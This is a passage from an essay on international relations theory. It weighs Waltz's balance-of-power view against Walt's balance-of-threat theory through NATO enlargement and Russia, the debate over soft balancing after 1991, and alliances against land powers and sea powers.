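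Governments, however, have routines that a volunteer in an online survey lacks. Intelligence agencies write assessments, ministries object, and several people have to agree before troops move. In October 1962, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, President Kennedy at first favoured bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba. After days of argument with his advisers, he chose a naval blockade instead. Deliberation seems to have helped, but so did the knowledge that the Soviet Union could retaliate, and a dominant state would have less reason to fear retaliation.

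Advisers are also subordinates, so they have reasons to study what their leader wants. Pomeroy cites the psychologist Roderick Kramer, who linked Lyndon Johnson's power to his growing paranoia over Vietnam. Johnson became convinced that foreign communists and Martin Luther King, among others, were plotting against his success there, and he berated the CIA director for failing to find proof. The agency's procedures worked to the extent that it did not produce the proof, but Johnson did not change his mind. In 2002 Congress, which does not work for the president, made the intelligence agencies produce a full estimate of Iraq's weapons.

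Organisations can also exaggerate danger when nobody in them is especially afraid. In the Cato Institute chapter's account of threat inflation, leaders first want an ambitious policy and then find a threat to justify it. An official who repeats claims about the threat long enough may come to believe them, and historians would then struggle to tell from the documents whether the fear or the policy came first.

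## NATO enlargement and why good intentions may not reassure

Waltz held that weaker states will worry about a dominant power's future conduct even if it behaves with restraint now, so officials can fear a stronger state without misjudging anything. NATO's enlargement is the most debated case. The alliance grew from 16 members at the end of the Cold War to 32 in 2024. Its leaders insisted that it threatened nobody, and most of them probably believed this. Russian governments objected anyway, and Russia later invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which both hoped to join.

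### Promises that a later government can break

The commitment problem that Debs and Monteiro saw in Iraq's weapons programme affects any promise by a government that will later be strong enough to break it. No court can enforce promises between governments, so they are only as reliable as each government's future interest in keeping them.

Ukraine's experience illustrates why a state's good intentions may not reassure its neighbours. Ukraine inherited a large part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal in 1991, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Ukraine gave up the warheads. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, may well have meant to keep that promise, but his successor, Vladimir Putin, seized Crimea in 2014.

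A country can also withdraw from a promise lawfully. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences let either side withdraw on six months' notice, and George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 over Russian objections. Any promise of restraint would have the same problem, including one about how a country would use a lead in artificial intelligence.

A weaker state can doubt that a strong one means well now, and also that it will continue to mean well. Good behaviour eases the first doubt much more than the second.

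### What Russian officials could learn from enlargement

Suppose that a Russian official in 1997 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that NATO is expansionist, meaning that it would use its strength against Russia if it could, and an 80 per cent chance that it is benign. NATO then decides to admit Poland. How suspicious he should become depends on how likely a benign alliance was to do the same. If an expansionist NATO would enlarge nine times out of ten, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives these answers:

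| Chance that a benign NATO would enlarge | Chance that NATO is expansionist, if it enlarges | Chance that NATO is expansionist, if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |

The bottom row describes what would happen among 100 hypothetical alliances, 20 expansionist and 80 benign. Eighteen of the expansionist alliances and 24 of the benign ones enlarge, so 18 of the 42 that enlarge, or 43 per cent, are expansionist. In the top row, both types enlarge equally often, so the official learns nothing about an alliance's type from its enlargement.

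A Russian official who knew American politics well had some reason to doubt that NATO enlargement was hostile. According to Marten's *NATO enlargement* (2020), Bill Clinton's administration was less concerned with containing Russia than with stopping ethnic conflict from spreading and keeping Central Europe democratic. It also feared losing influence if the European Union made its own security arrangements, a motive Moscow would hardly have seen as neutral. Waltz pointed to votes and money, noting that Clinton promoted enlargement in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, where many voters had East European roots, and that American arms companies lobbied for it because new members would have to buy modern weapons. If Waltz was right about these motives, enlargement was poor evidence of hostility towards Russia, but better evidence that Russian objections counted for little in Washington.

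An official less familiar with American elections could reasonably have started lower in the table. NATO's enemy had disappeared, and a benign alliance might have offered Central Europe something milder than membership. To an official who reasoned this way, enlargement was alarming, and restraint would have been very reassuring.

The table covers only NATO's intentions at the time. Suppose that Russian officials had been 95 per cent sure that NATO was benign, but thought that a benign alliance had a 2 per cent chance each year of turning hostile and would then stay hostile. The chance of facing a hostile NATO twenty years later would be about 37 per cent. If they had been certain that NATO was benign, it would still be about 33 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, but any small yearly risk adds up over decades. Enlargement also meant that a hostile NATO would be closer to Moscow, so it could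 alarm officials whose opinion of the alliance had not worsened.

*Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (Kydd, 2001) uses game theory to analyse a dilemma of enlargement, which can build trust between NATO and its new members but alarm Russia. NATO could not be sure which applicants would make cooperative allies, so it set conditions, such as civilian control of the army and the settlement of disputes with neighbours. Hungary and Romania, for example, signed a treaty in 1996 confirming their border. Such conditions build trust if they are demanding enough to deter uncooperative states but still worth meeting for cooperative ones. They do nothing to reassure a country left outside, which may see the larger alliance as a potential enemy. The dilemma depends on uncertainty on both sides. NATO would not have needed the conditions as a test if it had known what its applicants would do, and Russia would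 have had little to fear from new members if it had been sure of NATO's present and future intentions.

### From the 1990 talks to Finland and Sweden

In early 1990 the Soviet Union still had a large army in East Germany, and Western governments wanted Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, to accept a reunified Germany inside NATO. On 9 February James Baker, the American secretary of state, asked him whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO or one tied to it, with assurances that NATO's jurisdiction would not shift "one inch eastward". Gorbachev replied that any expansion of NATO's zone was unacceptable and, by his own account, Baker agreed. Baker has always maintained that his question was hypothetical. These details come from *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order* (Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues, 2024), a journal forum on the historian Mary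 Sarotte's book *Not One Inch*.

The treaty that settled Germany's status in September 1990 kept foreign troops out of the former East Germany but did not limit NATO enlargement further east. In November Gorbachev signed the Charter of Paris, which affirmed every state's right to choose its own security arrangements.

Historians still disagree about what the assurances covered. The forum's editor holds that Baker and Gorbachev were talking only about East Germany. But Philip Zelikow, who then handled European security at the White House, quotes an American cable of 4 February on Baker's meeting with the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher. According to the cable, Genscher wanted to assure Moscow that NATO would not extend to East Germany "nor anywhere else in Eastern Europe". Zelikow explains that Genscher expected a new pan-European security system to absorb NATO, so he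 was not promising anything about what NATO would do if it survived. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NATO Expansion*, a copy of a briefing by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, argues that the February talks explicitly concerned Central and Eastern Europe.

Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2016) finds in *Deal or No Deal* that American officials kept giving informal assurances against NATO expansion until the autumn, while quietly keeping the option to expand. He concludes that enlargement broke the "spirit" of the talks. Sarotte accepts that Western officials raised the idea of not expanding NATO, but calls the Russian claim of a broken promise a "betrayal myth" because Gorbachev never secured an agreement.

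It matters little for Waltz's argument which of them is right. Baker left the State Department in 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Clinton did not consider himself bound by what Baker had said in a meeting. A written promise would have been more embarrassing to abandon, but Russia in the 1990s would still have been too weak to enforce it.

Clinton first offered the former communist states, including Russia, the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation without a promise of defence. By late 1994 his administration had decided to enlarge NATO. In May 1997 NATO and Russia signed the Founding Act, which Marten describes as giving Russia a voice but not a veto. NATO said it had no plan to put nuclear weapons in new member states. It also pledged not to permanently station substantial combat forces there "in the current and foreseeable security environment", a phrase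 that left NATO free to decide when the environment had changed. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in March 1999. Seven more countries joined in 2004, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had been part of the Soviet Union.

At the Bucharest summit in April 2008, George W. Bush wanted to put Ukraine and Georgia on the formal path to membership, but France and Germany opposed this. As a compromise, the allies declared that both countries "will become members of NATO" but gave no date. That August, after Georgia attacked the breakaway region of South Ossetia, Russia invaded Georgia. In February 2014, after mass protests, Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled to Russia. Russian troops then seized Crimea, and Moscow backed a separatist war in eastern Ukraine. In December 2021 Russia demanded a binding guarantee against further enlargement. NATO refused, and in February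 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine on a much larger scale. Finland responded by joining NATO in April 2023, and Sweden followed in March 2024.

### Why the new members wanted to join

The Central European governments had the same worry about Russia that Waltz expected others to have about the United States. Yeltsin was promising cooperation and democracy, but nobody knew who would succeed him. John Herbst, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, argues in the forum that NATO enlarged mainly because Moscow's former clients were determined to be safe from future Russian domination. They had seen Russia support separatists in Georgia and Moldova in the early 1990s, sometimes with troops who doubled as peacekeepers, years before there was much public discussion of admitting particular countries to NATO. Marten adds that in 1990 a Soviet deputy foreign minister tried to bribe Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia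 to stay unaligned. The three countries began asking for NATO membership almost at once.

The countries seeking NATO membership also had economic reasons, since they saw meeting NATO's entry conditions as a first step towards joining the European Union. They were not preparing for an imminent attack. Poland cut its armed forces to about a third of their late Soviet-era size and, in the 2000s, did not seriously plan to defend its own territory. Waltz thought these countries' military security was not in jeopardy and that spending money on weapons would slow their economic growth. This was a fair description of the 1990s, but membership was also insurance against what a later Russian government might do, and it was easier to get while Russia was weak.

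NATO's protection also depends on a promise. Americans elect a president every four years, and in January 2026 the president threatened to take territory from Denmark, a founding member of the alliance.

### Waltz's warnings and what followed

Waltz wrote in 2000 that the reasons for enlarging NATO were weak and the reasons against strong.

| What Waltz warned of | What happened |
|---|---|
| NATO would find no logical place to stop west of Russia | It admitted the Baltic states in 2004 and promised membership to Ukraine and Georgia in 2008 |
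| Enlargement would weaken Russian liberals and strengthen their opponents | Putin dismantled most of Russia's democracy |
| It would reduce hope of further large cuts in nuclear weapons | Russia and the United States agreed cuts in 2002 and 2010, but the last treaty expired in February 2026 |
| It would push Russia towards China | The two countries became close partners, especially after Western sanctions in 2014 and 2022 |
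| Trouble in the Balkans might halt enlargement | Thirteen more countries joined |

Waltz foresaw the quarrel over Ukraine particularly well. He noted that NATO had held naval exercises with Ukraine in 1997, and that Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former American national security adviser, had told Kyiv in 1998 to prepare for membership by 2010. But his accurate predictions do not prove that he had found the cause. Russian liberals also suffered from the financial crash of 1998, and two wars in Chechnya helped their opponents. Sanctions did more than NATO enlargement to make Russia depend on China, and Western governments imposed them because Russia had attacked Ukraine.

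### Whether Russian leaders were alarmed

Russian leaders certainly disliked enlargement, but it is harder to tell how much they feared it. Some of the best evidence comes from private records. Before the Bucharest summit, William Burns, the American ambassador in Moscow, warned Washington in a secret cable that Russia would treat Ukrainian and Georgian membership as a direct military threat. In December 2025 the National Security Archive published transcripts of Putin's conversations with Bush, obtained through a lawsuit. On 6 April 2008, days after the summit, Putin told Bush that Ukrainian membership would create "a field of conflict for you and us", according to a passage quoted by Racket News, an opinion newsletter. Novyny.LIVE's *The US has declassified conversations between Putin and Bush* reports that he also said Russia would rely on anti-NATO forces inside Ukraine.

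A private warning deserves more weight than a speech, but Putin had reason to exaggerate because he wanted to change his listener's policy. He threatened trouble over Ukraine, which is different from fearing that NATO would attack Russia.

The military record gives little sign that Russia feared an attack. Marten notes that the United States had around 350,000 troops in Europe in the mid-1980s and just over 52,000 in 2015, and that it withdrew its last tanks from Germany in 2013. NATO seems to have had no formal plan to defend Poland or the Baltic states until 2010. At a 2007 security conference in Munich, Putin complained of new American bases with up to 5,000 men each, but the agreements with Romania and Bulgaria allowed at most 1,700 and 2,500 respectively. Russia kept reducing its own forces in the districts facing NATO until 2014, whereas a government that expected an invasion would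 have reinforced them.

This evidence weakens the claim that Russia feared an attack soon, but it does not settle the question Waltz raised. Russian planners could feel safe behind their nuclear weapons and still dislike what NATO might become in twenty years. From 2017 NATO stationed multinational battalions in Poland and the Baltic states, and it added more troops after 2022. These deployments were a fair response to Russia's attacks on Ukraine, but they also show how quickly new territory can become a base for forces.

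Marten attributes the downturn in relations mostly to Russia's loss of status, and thinks other disputes probably mattered more than NATO's new members. She lists the alliance's bombing of Serbia in 1999, the invasion of Iraq, American missile defences and the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011. In Pomeroy's survey of the Russian elite, however, those who thought Russia had grown stronger were the most alarmed, which complicates the explanation based on lost status.

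Marten is right that NATO did not need new members to bomb Serbia, but a Russian official judging the alliance moving towards him would not have separated its enlargement from the bombing. NATO began bombing twelve days after Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined, without the Security Council's approval and against a state that had not attacked any member. Even an official who accepted that NATO meant to protect Kosovo's Albanians could learn from this that it would use force outside its own territory despite Russia's objections.

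### Whether alarm caused the wars

In *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2014), Mearsheimer argued that NATO enlargement was the root of Russia's conflict with Ukraine. Person and McFaul (2022), in *What Putin Fears Most*, reply that Putin feared a successful democracy next door, because Russians might want one too. They argue that he became more hostile after popular uprisings, including those in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004, Russia itself in 2011 and Ukraine again in 2013–14. The timing of NATO's growth does not match this pattern. In late 2001 Putin said that Russia could not forbid the Baltic states to seek more security, and in May 2002 he called Ukraine's relations with NATO a matter for the two of them. Dmitry Medvedev, president from 2008 to 2012, spoke of a full partnership with NATO at its 2010 summit.

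The timing fits 2014 well. The protests in Ukraine began because Yanukovych had refused to sign an agreement with the European Union, and Ukrainian law at the time barred the country from joining military alliances. The timing fits 2007 and 2008 badly, because Putin's Munich speech came more than two years after Ukraine's Orange Revolution and the 2008 dispute at the Bucharest summit was about NATO membership. Putin's mild words in 2001 and 2002 are also weak evidence that he was content, because he wanted a partnership with Bush and could not have kept the Baltic states out of NATO anyway.

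Democracy and NATO are hard to separate in Ukraine. The Orange Revolution brought to power a president who wanted to join the alliance, so one event threatened Putin in both ways. Doris and Graham make this objection to Person and McFaul in *What Putin Fights For*, arguing that Russian leaders saw the two as parts of one Western effort to contain Russia. Mearsheimer's account also included the European Union's expansion and Western support for Ukrainian democrats, so he is closer to Person and McFaul on the facts than their titles suggest.

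A third explanation is that Putin wanted to control Ukraine for its own sake. In 2021 he published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. In September 2022 he declared four more Ukrainian provinces part of Russia, which he did not need to do to keep Ukraine out of NATO. The Bush transcripts suggest that he had long held this attitude. Kyiv Post found bitterness about the Soviet collapse in a June 2001 conversation, before the Baltic states joined NATO. According to Novinite's *US Transcripts Reveal Putin’s NATO Overtures* (2025), at the same meeting he raised the possibility of Russia joining NATO, and the transcripts also show him calling Ukraine "artificial".

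Finland's accession more than doubled NATO's land border with Russia. Putin said in 2022 that Russia had no quarrel with Finland or Sweden, though it would respond if NATO put forces there, and the Russian army moved troops from the Finnish border to Ukraine. Russia later announced new units for the region. If NATO on the border were intolerable in itself, Russia should have reacted far more sharply. The comparison is limited because Russia had few soldiers to spare and Finland had already been cooperating closely with NATO for years. Still, it suggests that Ukraine mattered to Putin for reasons that did not apply to Finland.

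Russian alarm about NATO probably contributed to the war with Georgia and the seizure of Crimea. It explains the 2022 invasion less well. Person and McFaul point out that NATO would not have admitted a country partly occupied by Russian troops, so Russia already had an effective veto. A Russian planner might answer that Western governments were arming and training Ukraine without admitting it. Even so, Putin could have waited instead of trying to take Kyiv.

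The commitment problem also made the war harder to stop. In talks in the spring of 2022, Ukraine offered to stay neutral in return for security guarantees. It wanted these from other countries because it no longer trusted Russian promises. Russian negotiators wanted a veto over whether the guarantors could come to Ukraine's aid, which would have made the guarantees worthless.

### Whether enlargement was a mistake

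NATO enlargement could have helped cause a war and still have been the better choice, or it could have been unwise even if Putin would have attacked Ukraine regardless. *Evaluating NATO Enlargement* (Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson, 2020) stresses that any judgment of the policy depends on what would have happened without enlargement, which nobody can observe.

Sarotte thinks the Partnership for Peace was the better course because it would have let the United States deepen its ties with Poland and Russia at the same time, without drawing a line that left Ukraine on the wrong side. Zelikow agrees, and regards the early commitments as gestures of solidarity, since no concrete threat existed then. Herbst replies that Russia was already trying to dominate its neighbours, and that without enlargement Central Europe might have fallen under its control again. In *Land rush*, van Hooft (2020)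 argues that enlargement stabilised Central and Eastern Europe but harmed European security in other ways.

Russia has attacked Georgia and Ukraine, which were outside NATO, and has not invaded any member. One would expect this if membership deters, but also if Putin cared most about Ukraine, so it does not show that he would otherwise have invaded Estonia. A Polish government in 1997 could not have known what Russia would do if Poland stayed outside NATO, and being wrong about Russia would have harmed Poland far more than the United States.

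The Bucharest declaration is much harder to defend than the admission of Poland. In it, NATO promised that Ukraine would one day become a member but gave it no protection in the meantime. If Russian leaders believed the promise, they had a reason to act before Ukraine joined. Marten doubts that they believed it, since the French and German opposition was public. But in that case the declaration gained Ukraine nothing and gave Putin a grievance he could cite for years.

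## Whether states balance against power or against threat

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic spent much of the 1990s trying to join the strongest military alliance in the world. Waltz's theory does not predict this. In 1988 he wrote that excessive power in one state or coalition "elicits the opposition of others", a line that Randall Schweller quotes in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994). The Central European governments worried more about a weak Russia nearby than a strong United States far away. Stephen Walt, a former student of Waltz's, built a theory around such choices.

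### Four sources of threat

In *The origins of alliances* (1987), Walt argues that states form alliances against threats, and that aggregate power is only one of four things that make a state threatening. Aggregate power is a state's total resources, such as population, industry and armed forces. Proximity matters because a neighbour is easier to attack than a distant country. Offensive capability is the means to take territory or bring down a government, so an army of tanks alarms others more than a line of coastal forts. Perceived intentions are what other governments believe the state wants to do. If two states were equal in the other three respects, Walt would expect governments to oppose the stronger one.

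Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states were more likely to ally against a threatening power than with it. His evidence is of limited use for understanding a world with one great power. Governments in the region could ask either Washington or Moscow for weapons and protection, but after 1991 a government that wanted to oppose the United States had no comparable power to ask.

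Because balance-of-threat theory relies on perceived intentions, it is also easy to fit to events afterwards. A researcher can say that a state felt threatened if it joined an alliance and did not if it stayed out. Testing the theory requires independent evidence of what officials believed, such as private records written before they chose a side.

### Western Europe after 1945 and the world after 1991

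| Case | If states oppose power | If states oppose threats | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe after 1945 | Lean towards the weaker superpower, the Soviet Union | Side with the distant United States against the nearby Soviet army | Most governments sought American protection |
| Major powers after 1991 | Arm or ally against the United States sooner or later | Oppose it little unless its conduct becomes aggressive | No military coalition formed, but several governments resisted the Iraq war |

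In 1945 the United States had a much larger economy than the Soviet Union and was the only country with atomic bombs. Britain and France still asked it to stay in Europe, and became founding members of NATO in 1949. Walt's factors explain why. The Soviet army was close and large enough to invade, and Moscow was imposing communist governments on its neighbours, while most American soldiers were going home.

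Waltz could reply that power should be measured where it can be used, and that the Soviet Union was the stronger state within reach of Paris. This is reasonable, but it brings in proximity and offensive capability, two of the factors Walt adds to total power. The European case therefore counts against a theory based on total resources, but it doesn't show that intentions matter.

Canada is a better test of whether intentions matter. Almost all its land border is with the United States, a superpower that could overrun it, yet for generations Canada did not arm against its neighbour. It may have thought resistance hopeless. But in late 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, began saying that Canada should become the fifty-first American state, and in June 2025 Canada signed a defence partnership with the European Union. The balance of power between Canada and the United States had hardly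 changed in those months, so Trump's words and tariffs are a more likely cause.

After 1991 the American lead grew, but no military coalition formed against the United States. The political scientist T. V. Paul, in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), puts the American share of world military spending at more than 47 per cent in 2004–05. The United States also accounted for about 60 per cent of the world's military research and development. China, France, Germany, India and Russia did not greatly increase their own military budgets in response. Layne, who had predicted in 1993 that new great powers would soon rise against the United States, later wrote that such predictions were "obviously" wrong, though he still thought the reasoning behind them was sound and that China might yet prove it right.

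Paul's explanation is close to Walt's. He argues that states form military coalitions when they fear for their existence as independent countries, and that none of these five saw the United States as that kind of threat. But four of the five had nuclear weapons, which would have protected them whatever the Americans intended. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence that they trusted Washington.

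Waltz treats his theory as one about the whole system and not about each state's choice of allies, and so do Christensen and Snyder in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*. This reading cannot be used to defend his forecast about the United States, because he said that other states would balance against it.

### What becomes of "whoever wields it"

If intentions matter, Waltz's phrase is wrong as a prediction of how other states will react, because the same fleet will provoke more opposition under a government that others distrust. But the phrase still holds as a claim about danger, and Walt himself gave a good reason for it. In a 1985 article, which the blog To Prove Nothing quotes, he wrote that to ally with the dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". He thought it safer to join states that cannot easily dominate their allies, because of what the dominant state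 could do later even if its intentions are good now.

Trusting a strong state can even increase the danger. If other governments oppose it only after it has behaved aggressively, they may start too late, because it may have extended its lead while it seemed peaceful. Its leaders also have a reason to appear benign until then, whatever they intend to do later.

Walt's theory gives a dominant state a reason to behave well, which a theory based on power alone cannot do. If power provoked the same opposition however a government used it, restraint would gain the government nothing abroad. Waltz urged the United States to show forbearance, advice that makes more sense on Walt's theory than on his own.

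Schweller argues, against both Waltz and Walt, that governments often join the stronger side to share in its gains rather than out of fear. Italy attacked France in June 1940, when Germany had nearly won, and Hungary took parts of Czechoslovakia with German help. A dominant state that can offer territory, money or trade may therefore attract partners who do not think it benign.

### Why opposing a very strong state is hard

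Safety from a dominant state is a collective good, so states benefit from it whether or not they helped provide it. Each government would like others to pay for the weapons and take the risks. The first government to act is also exposed, because the dominant state can punish it before others join. One contribution to *World Out of Balance* (2011), a symposium in the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs*, gives both reasons for the lack of opposition to the United States, arguing that European governments wanted to save money and China did not want to provoke countermeasures before it was ready.

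Suppose that a dominant state has 50 units of military strength and that six other states have 20, 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4, or 55 in all. A coalition needs 50 units to check the dominant state. If the smallest state stays out, the other five still have 51, but if any other state stays out, the rest have at most 49. The dominant state therefore needs to frighten or buy off only one of the five larger states to stop the coalition from checking it.

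Suppose that a government gains 10 points by joining a coalition that succeeds and loses 20 by joining one that fails, because the dominant state takes revenge. If one of the five stays out, the coalition fails and that government neither gains nor loses. A government should join only if it thinks the chance of success is more than two-thirds. If it is 90 per cent sure that each of the other four will join, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them will join is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. That is just below two-thirds, so the government stays out even though it considers each partner reliable.

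The difficulty changes with the dominant state's strength:

| Strength of the dominant state | Which coalitions can check it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Many, including the two largest states alone | Each state can leave the work to others |
| 50 | Only one that includes all of the five largest | No state can count on all the others |
| 56 | None | The six together have only 55 |

Governments may do too little against a state with 30 units because each expects the others to act. If the state has 50 units, none of the five can leave the work to the others, but each has good reason to fear that the others won't do their part. A treaty that everybody signs on the same day would reduce that fear, but negotiating it takes time, which the dominant state can use to make separate offers.

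Real states differ in more than their strength. *The Balance of Power*, a formal study of how coalitions protect their members, lists other reasons balancing can fail, including uncertainty, aversion to conflict, new offensive technology and rigid political rivalries. Rivalries mattered greatly after 1991. China and India disputed their border, as Russia and Japan did the Kuril Islands. If Russia had built an army large enough to worry Washington, it would have alarmed Poland and China first.

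Brooks and Wohlforth (2008) argued in *World Out of Balance* that the United States had become too powerful for opposition to be worth attempting. According to a 2015 review by the political scientist Oliver Stuenkel, they thought that American power was more concentrated than any other state's in three centuries, and that outside pressure had therefore largely stopped limiting American security policy. On their account, neither Waltz's theory nor Walt's applied. If they are right, a larger lead makes opposition less likely, the reverse of what Waltz forecast. That would make his warning about unchecked power more serious, because other states would be less likely to resist the dominant one.

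Their argument depends on what a check has to achieve. The example above assumed that a coalition must match the dominant state, but a state can deter an attack on itself with much less. Paul similarly argues that rough equality is often enough in the nuclear age, and he finds it unclear why China and Russia together could not achieve it. A country may therefore be able to protect its own territory without being able to stop an American war elsewhere.

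Stuenkel thinks events disproved the claim that the United States faced almost no outside constraint. His examples of balancing are Russia's seizure of Crimea, China's island-building in the South China Sea, and the refusal of Brazil, India, China and South Africa to join the Western effort to isolate Russia in 2014. The first two took place close to the challenger's territory, where it is easiest to resist a distant power. They show that the United States could not control every region, but not that anyone could have stopped it from invading Iraq.

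### Land powers and sea powers

Jack Levy and William Thompson suspected that scholars had generalised about balancing from the wrong cases. The usual examples, such as Napoleonic France, are land powers on the European continent. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) separately examines Europe, where the leading state had the strongest army, and the global maritime system, led by the Netherlands, then Britain, then the United States. For each system, it compares how concentrated power was over five centuries with how often other great powers formed alliances against the leader or with it, and how large those alliances were.

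Great powers often formed coalitions against the leading power in Europe, but much less often against the leading power at sea. At sea, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller when power was more concentrated. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger numbers. An earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007), finds that in Europe they balanced systematically only against leading land powers that came close to hegemony.

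Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what armies and navies can do. In passages that the blog American Power reproduces, they argue that a large army can cross a frontier, depose a government and occupy a country, whereas sea powers have smaller armies and mainly want trade. Other great powers may resent the leading sea power's control of markets, but they resent invasion far more. They may even gain from the order it maintains, or want its help against a stronger neighbour.

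Their results suggest that "whoever wields it" is too broad, since great powers reacted differently to different kinds of strength. But the test cannot separate the effect of sea power from that of other factors. Water separated Britain and the United States from the great powers of the European continent, and the three leading sea powers were all trading states with fairly strong representative assemblies. Governments may have been responding to distance or to institutions. They may also have allied with Britain mainly because they feared France or Germany, in which case the alliances are weak evidence of how they felt about Britain.

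There were exceptions. While Britain was fighting its American colonies, France, Spain and the Netherlands went to war against it, and Russia led a league of neutral states to resist British searches of their ships.

The findings also cover only great powers. Levy and Thompson quote Norman Angell, a British writer who argued in 1915 that the world did not fear British sea power because it "does not encroach on social and political freedom". But Britain ruled India at the time. A sea power could treat France mildly while conquering territory in Asia, so the lack of a great-power coalition against it does not show that its power was harmless.

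The Heritage Foundation's *Thinking About a Day Without Sea Power* quotes Levy and Thompson's conclusion that alliances with the United States during and after the Cold War fit a five-century pattern. The fit is imperfect because American forces, unlike the navies of earlier leaders, could carry a large army across an ocean and overthrow a government within weeks, as they did in Iraq. Levy and Thompson warned in 2007 that the patterns they found probably do not apply to other systems.

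### Soft balancing

By 2005 nobody could point to a military coalition against the United States, so the dispute moved to milder forms of opposition. That summer *International Security* published four articles on soft balancing, which means opposing a stronger state by diplomatic, economic or institutional means without a military alliance. In Paul's version, states make limited agreements and cooperate in bodies such as the United Nations, and could turn these arrangements into real alliances if the strong state became more threatening. His two cases are resistance to the Kosovo war in 1999 and the Iraq war in 2002–03.

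Robert Pape's *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) lists several ways a government can oppose a stronger state. It can refuse that state the use of its territory, delay a war through international institutions, build trading groups that exclude the stronger state, or signal its readiness to join a later coalition. Pape's view is closer to Walt's than to Waltz's, because he thought George W. Bush's doctrine of preventive war had caused the new opposition by damaging America's reputation for good intentions.

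Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied in *Waiting for Balancing* (2005) that other states were not pushing back against the United States. They argued that American policy after 2001, though aggressive, was aimed at terrorists and a few hostile governments, and so did not threaten the other major powers. They found no reliable way to distinguish soft balancing from routine diplomatic friction.

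Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, made the most systematic reply. They argued that an act counts as soft balancing only if a government would not have done it had the United States been less powerful. They compared soft balancing with four other explanations: economic interest, regional security, policy disagreement, and domestic politics. They found no support for soft balancing in any of the four cases their opponents cited most often.

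Ordinary motives are easy to find in each case. Russia helped Iran with its nuclear programme and sold weapons to China and India when its own government was buying little from its factories. European governments wanted forces that could handle another Bosnia without American help. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, opposed war with Iraq during a close election campaign in 2002, and won. Mearsheimer suggested another motive for greater European independence: fear that the Americans would leave, which is almost the opposite of fearing their power.

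### Telling opposition from disagreement

Brooks and Wohlforth's test is right in principle but hard to apply to Iraq. A much weaker United States could not have invaded Iraq, so France would have had no invasion to oppose. It is easier to compare French and German conduct at times when the United States was about equally dominant but did different things. France sent troops to the 1991 war against Iraq, and both countries took part in the bombing of Serbia in 1999. They opposed the United States in 2003, so they were probably reacting to that war rather than to American power itself.

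A government that wants to weaken a stronger state would be expected to resist it on many issues, even when doing so harms its own interests. In 2003 Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq at the United Nations, but it let American forces use their bases in Germany and fly through German airspace, and German soldiers helped to guard the bases. France, which also opposed the invasion, returned to NATO's integrated military command in 2009.

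Friction between allies was also common before 1991. In the decade after the Cuban missile crisis, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of gold from the American Treasury to undermine the dollar-based monetary system. America's main European allies would not help in Vietnam, and West Germany and Japan resisted changes to their currencies. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that few people mistook these quarrels for rivalry, because they could compare them with the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Without that comparison, observers after 1991 could more easily mistake a dispute for the start of a coalition against the United States.

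What leaders say is weak evidence that their states are balancing. The presidents of France, Russia and China all spoke of restoring a multipolar world, and Joffe thought the purpose of the campaign against the Iraq war was "to contain and constrain American power". But Daniel Nexon, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2009, observes that leaders find the language of balancing useful for justifying their policies. For example, a president who wants to protect a contract may talk about multipolarity because it sounds better.

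Supporters of soft balancing theory also tend to choose cases where opposition occurred. In *Restraining Great Powers* (2019), a roundtable on a later book by Paul, Steve Chan asks for cases in which the theory predicts soft balancing but none took place. Other reviewers there worry that Paul has widened the concept too far. BRICS, a forum for large emerging economies formed by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, illustrates the problem. According to Paul, He and Wivel (2025), it admitted four more countries in 2024. One was Iran, which is hostile to the United States, but another was the United Arab Emirates, which hosts American forces, so joining the group is not by itself a sign of opposition.

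*Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) draws its evidence from Latin American opposition to American intervention between 1898 and 1936 rather than from the Iraq dispute. In those years the United States occupied Nicaragua, Haiti and the Dominican Republic, and no country in the region could resist it militarily. Latin American governments instead pressed for a legal rule against intervention at successive inter-American conferences. The United States accepted the rule with reservations in 1933 and without them in 1936.

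This is a better case than Iraq, because the campaign lasted for decades, involved many governments and concerned what a much stronger neighbour could do to all of them. Other causes helped, including the expense of the occupations during the Depression. The rule also depended on American willingness to keep it, and in 1965 the United States sent more than 20,000 troops to the Dominican Republic.

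## When balancing failed and empires formed

Waltz expected other states to balance American power after 1991 because, as he wrote in 1993, "hegemony leads to balance" and had done so for as many centuries as anyone could contemplate. But most of the evidence for this came from modern Europe, where no state ever conquered the whole system. Some states elsewhere succeeded. In the third century BCE alone, one Chinese kingdom conquered all its rivals, and the Maurya dynasty ruled most of India.

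### Eight studies outside modern Europe

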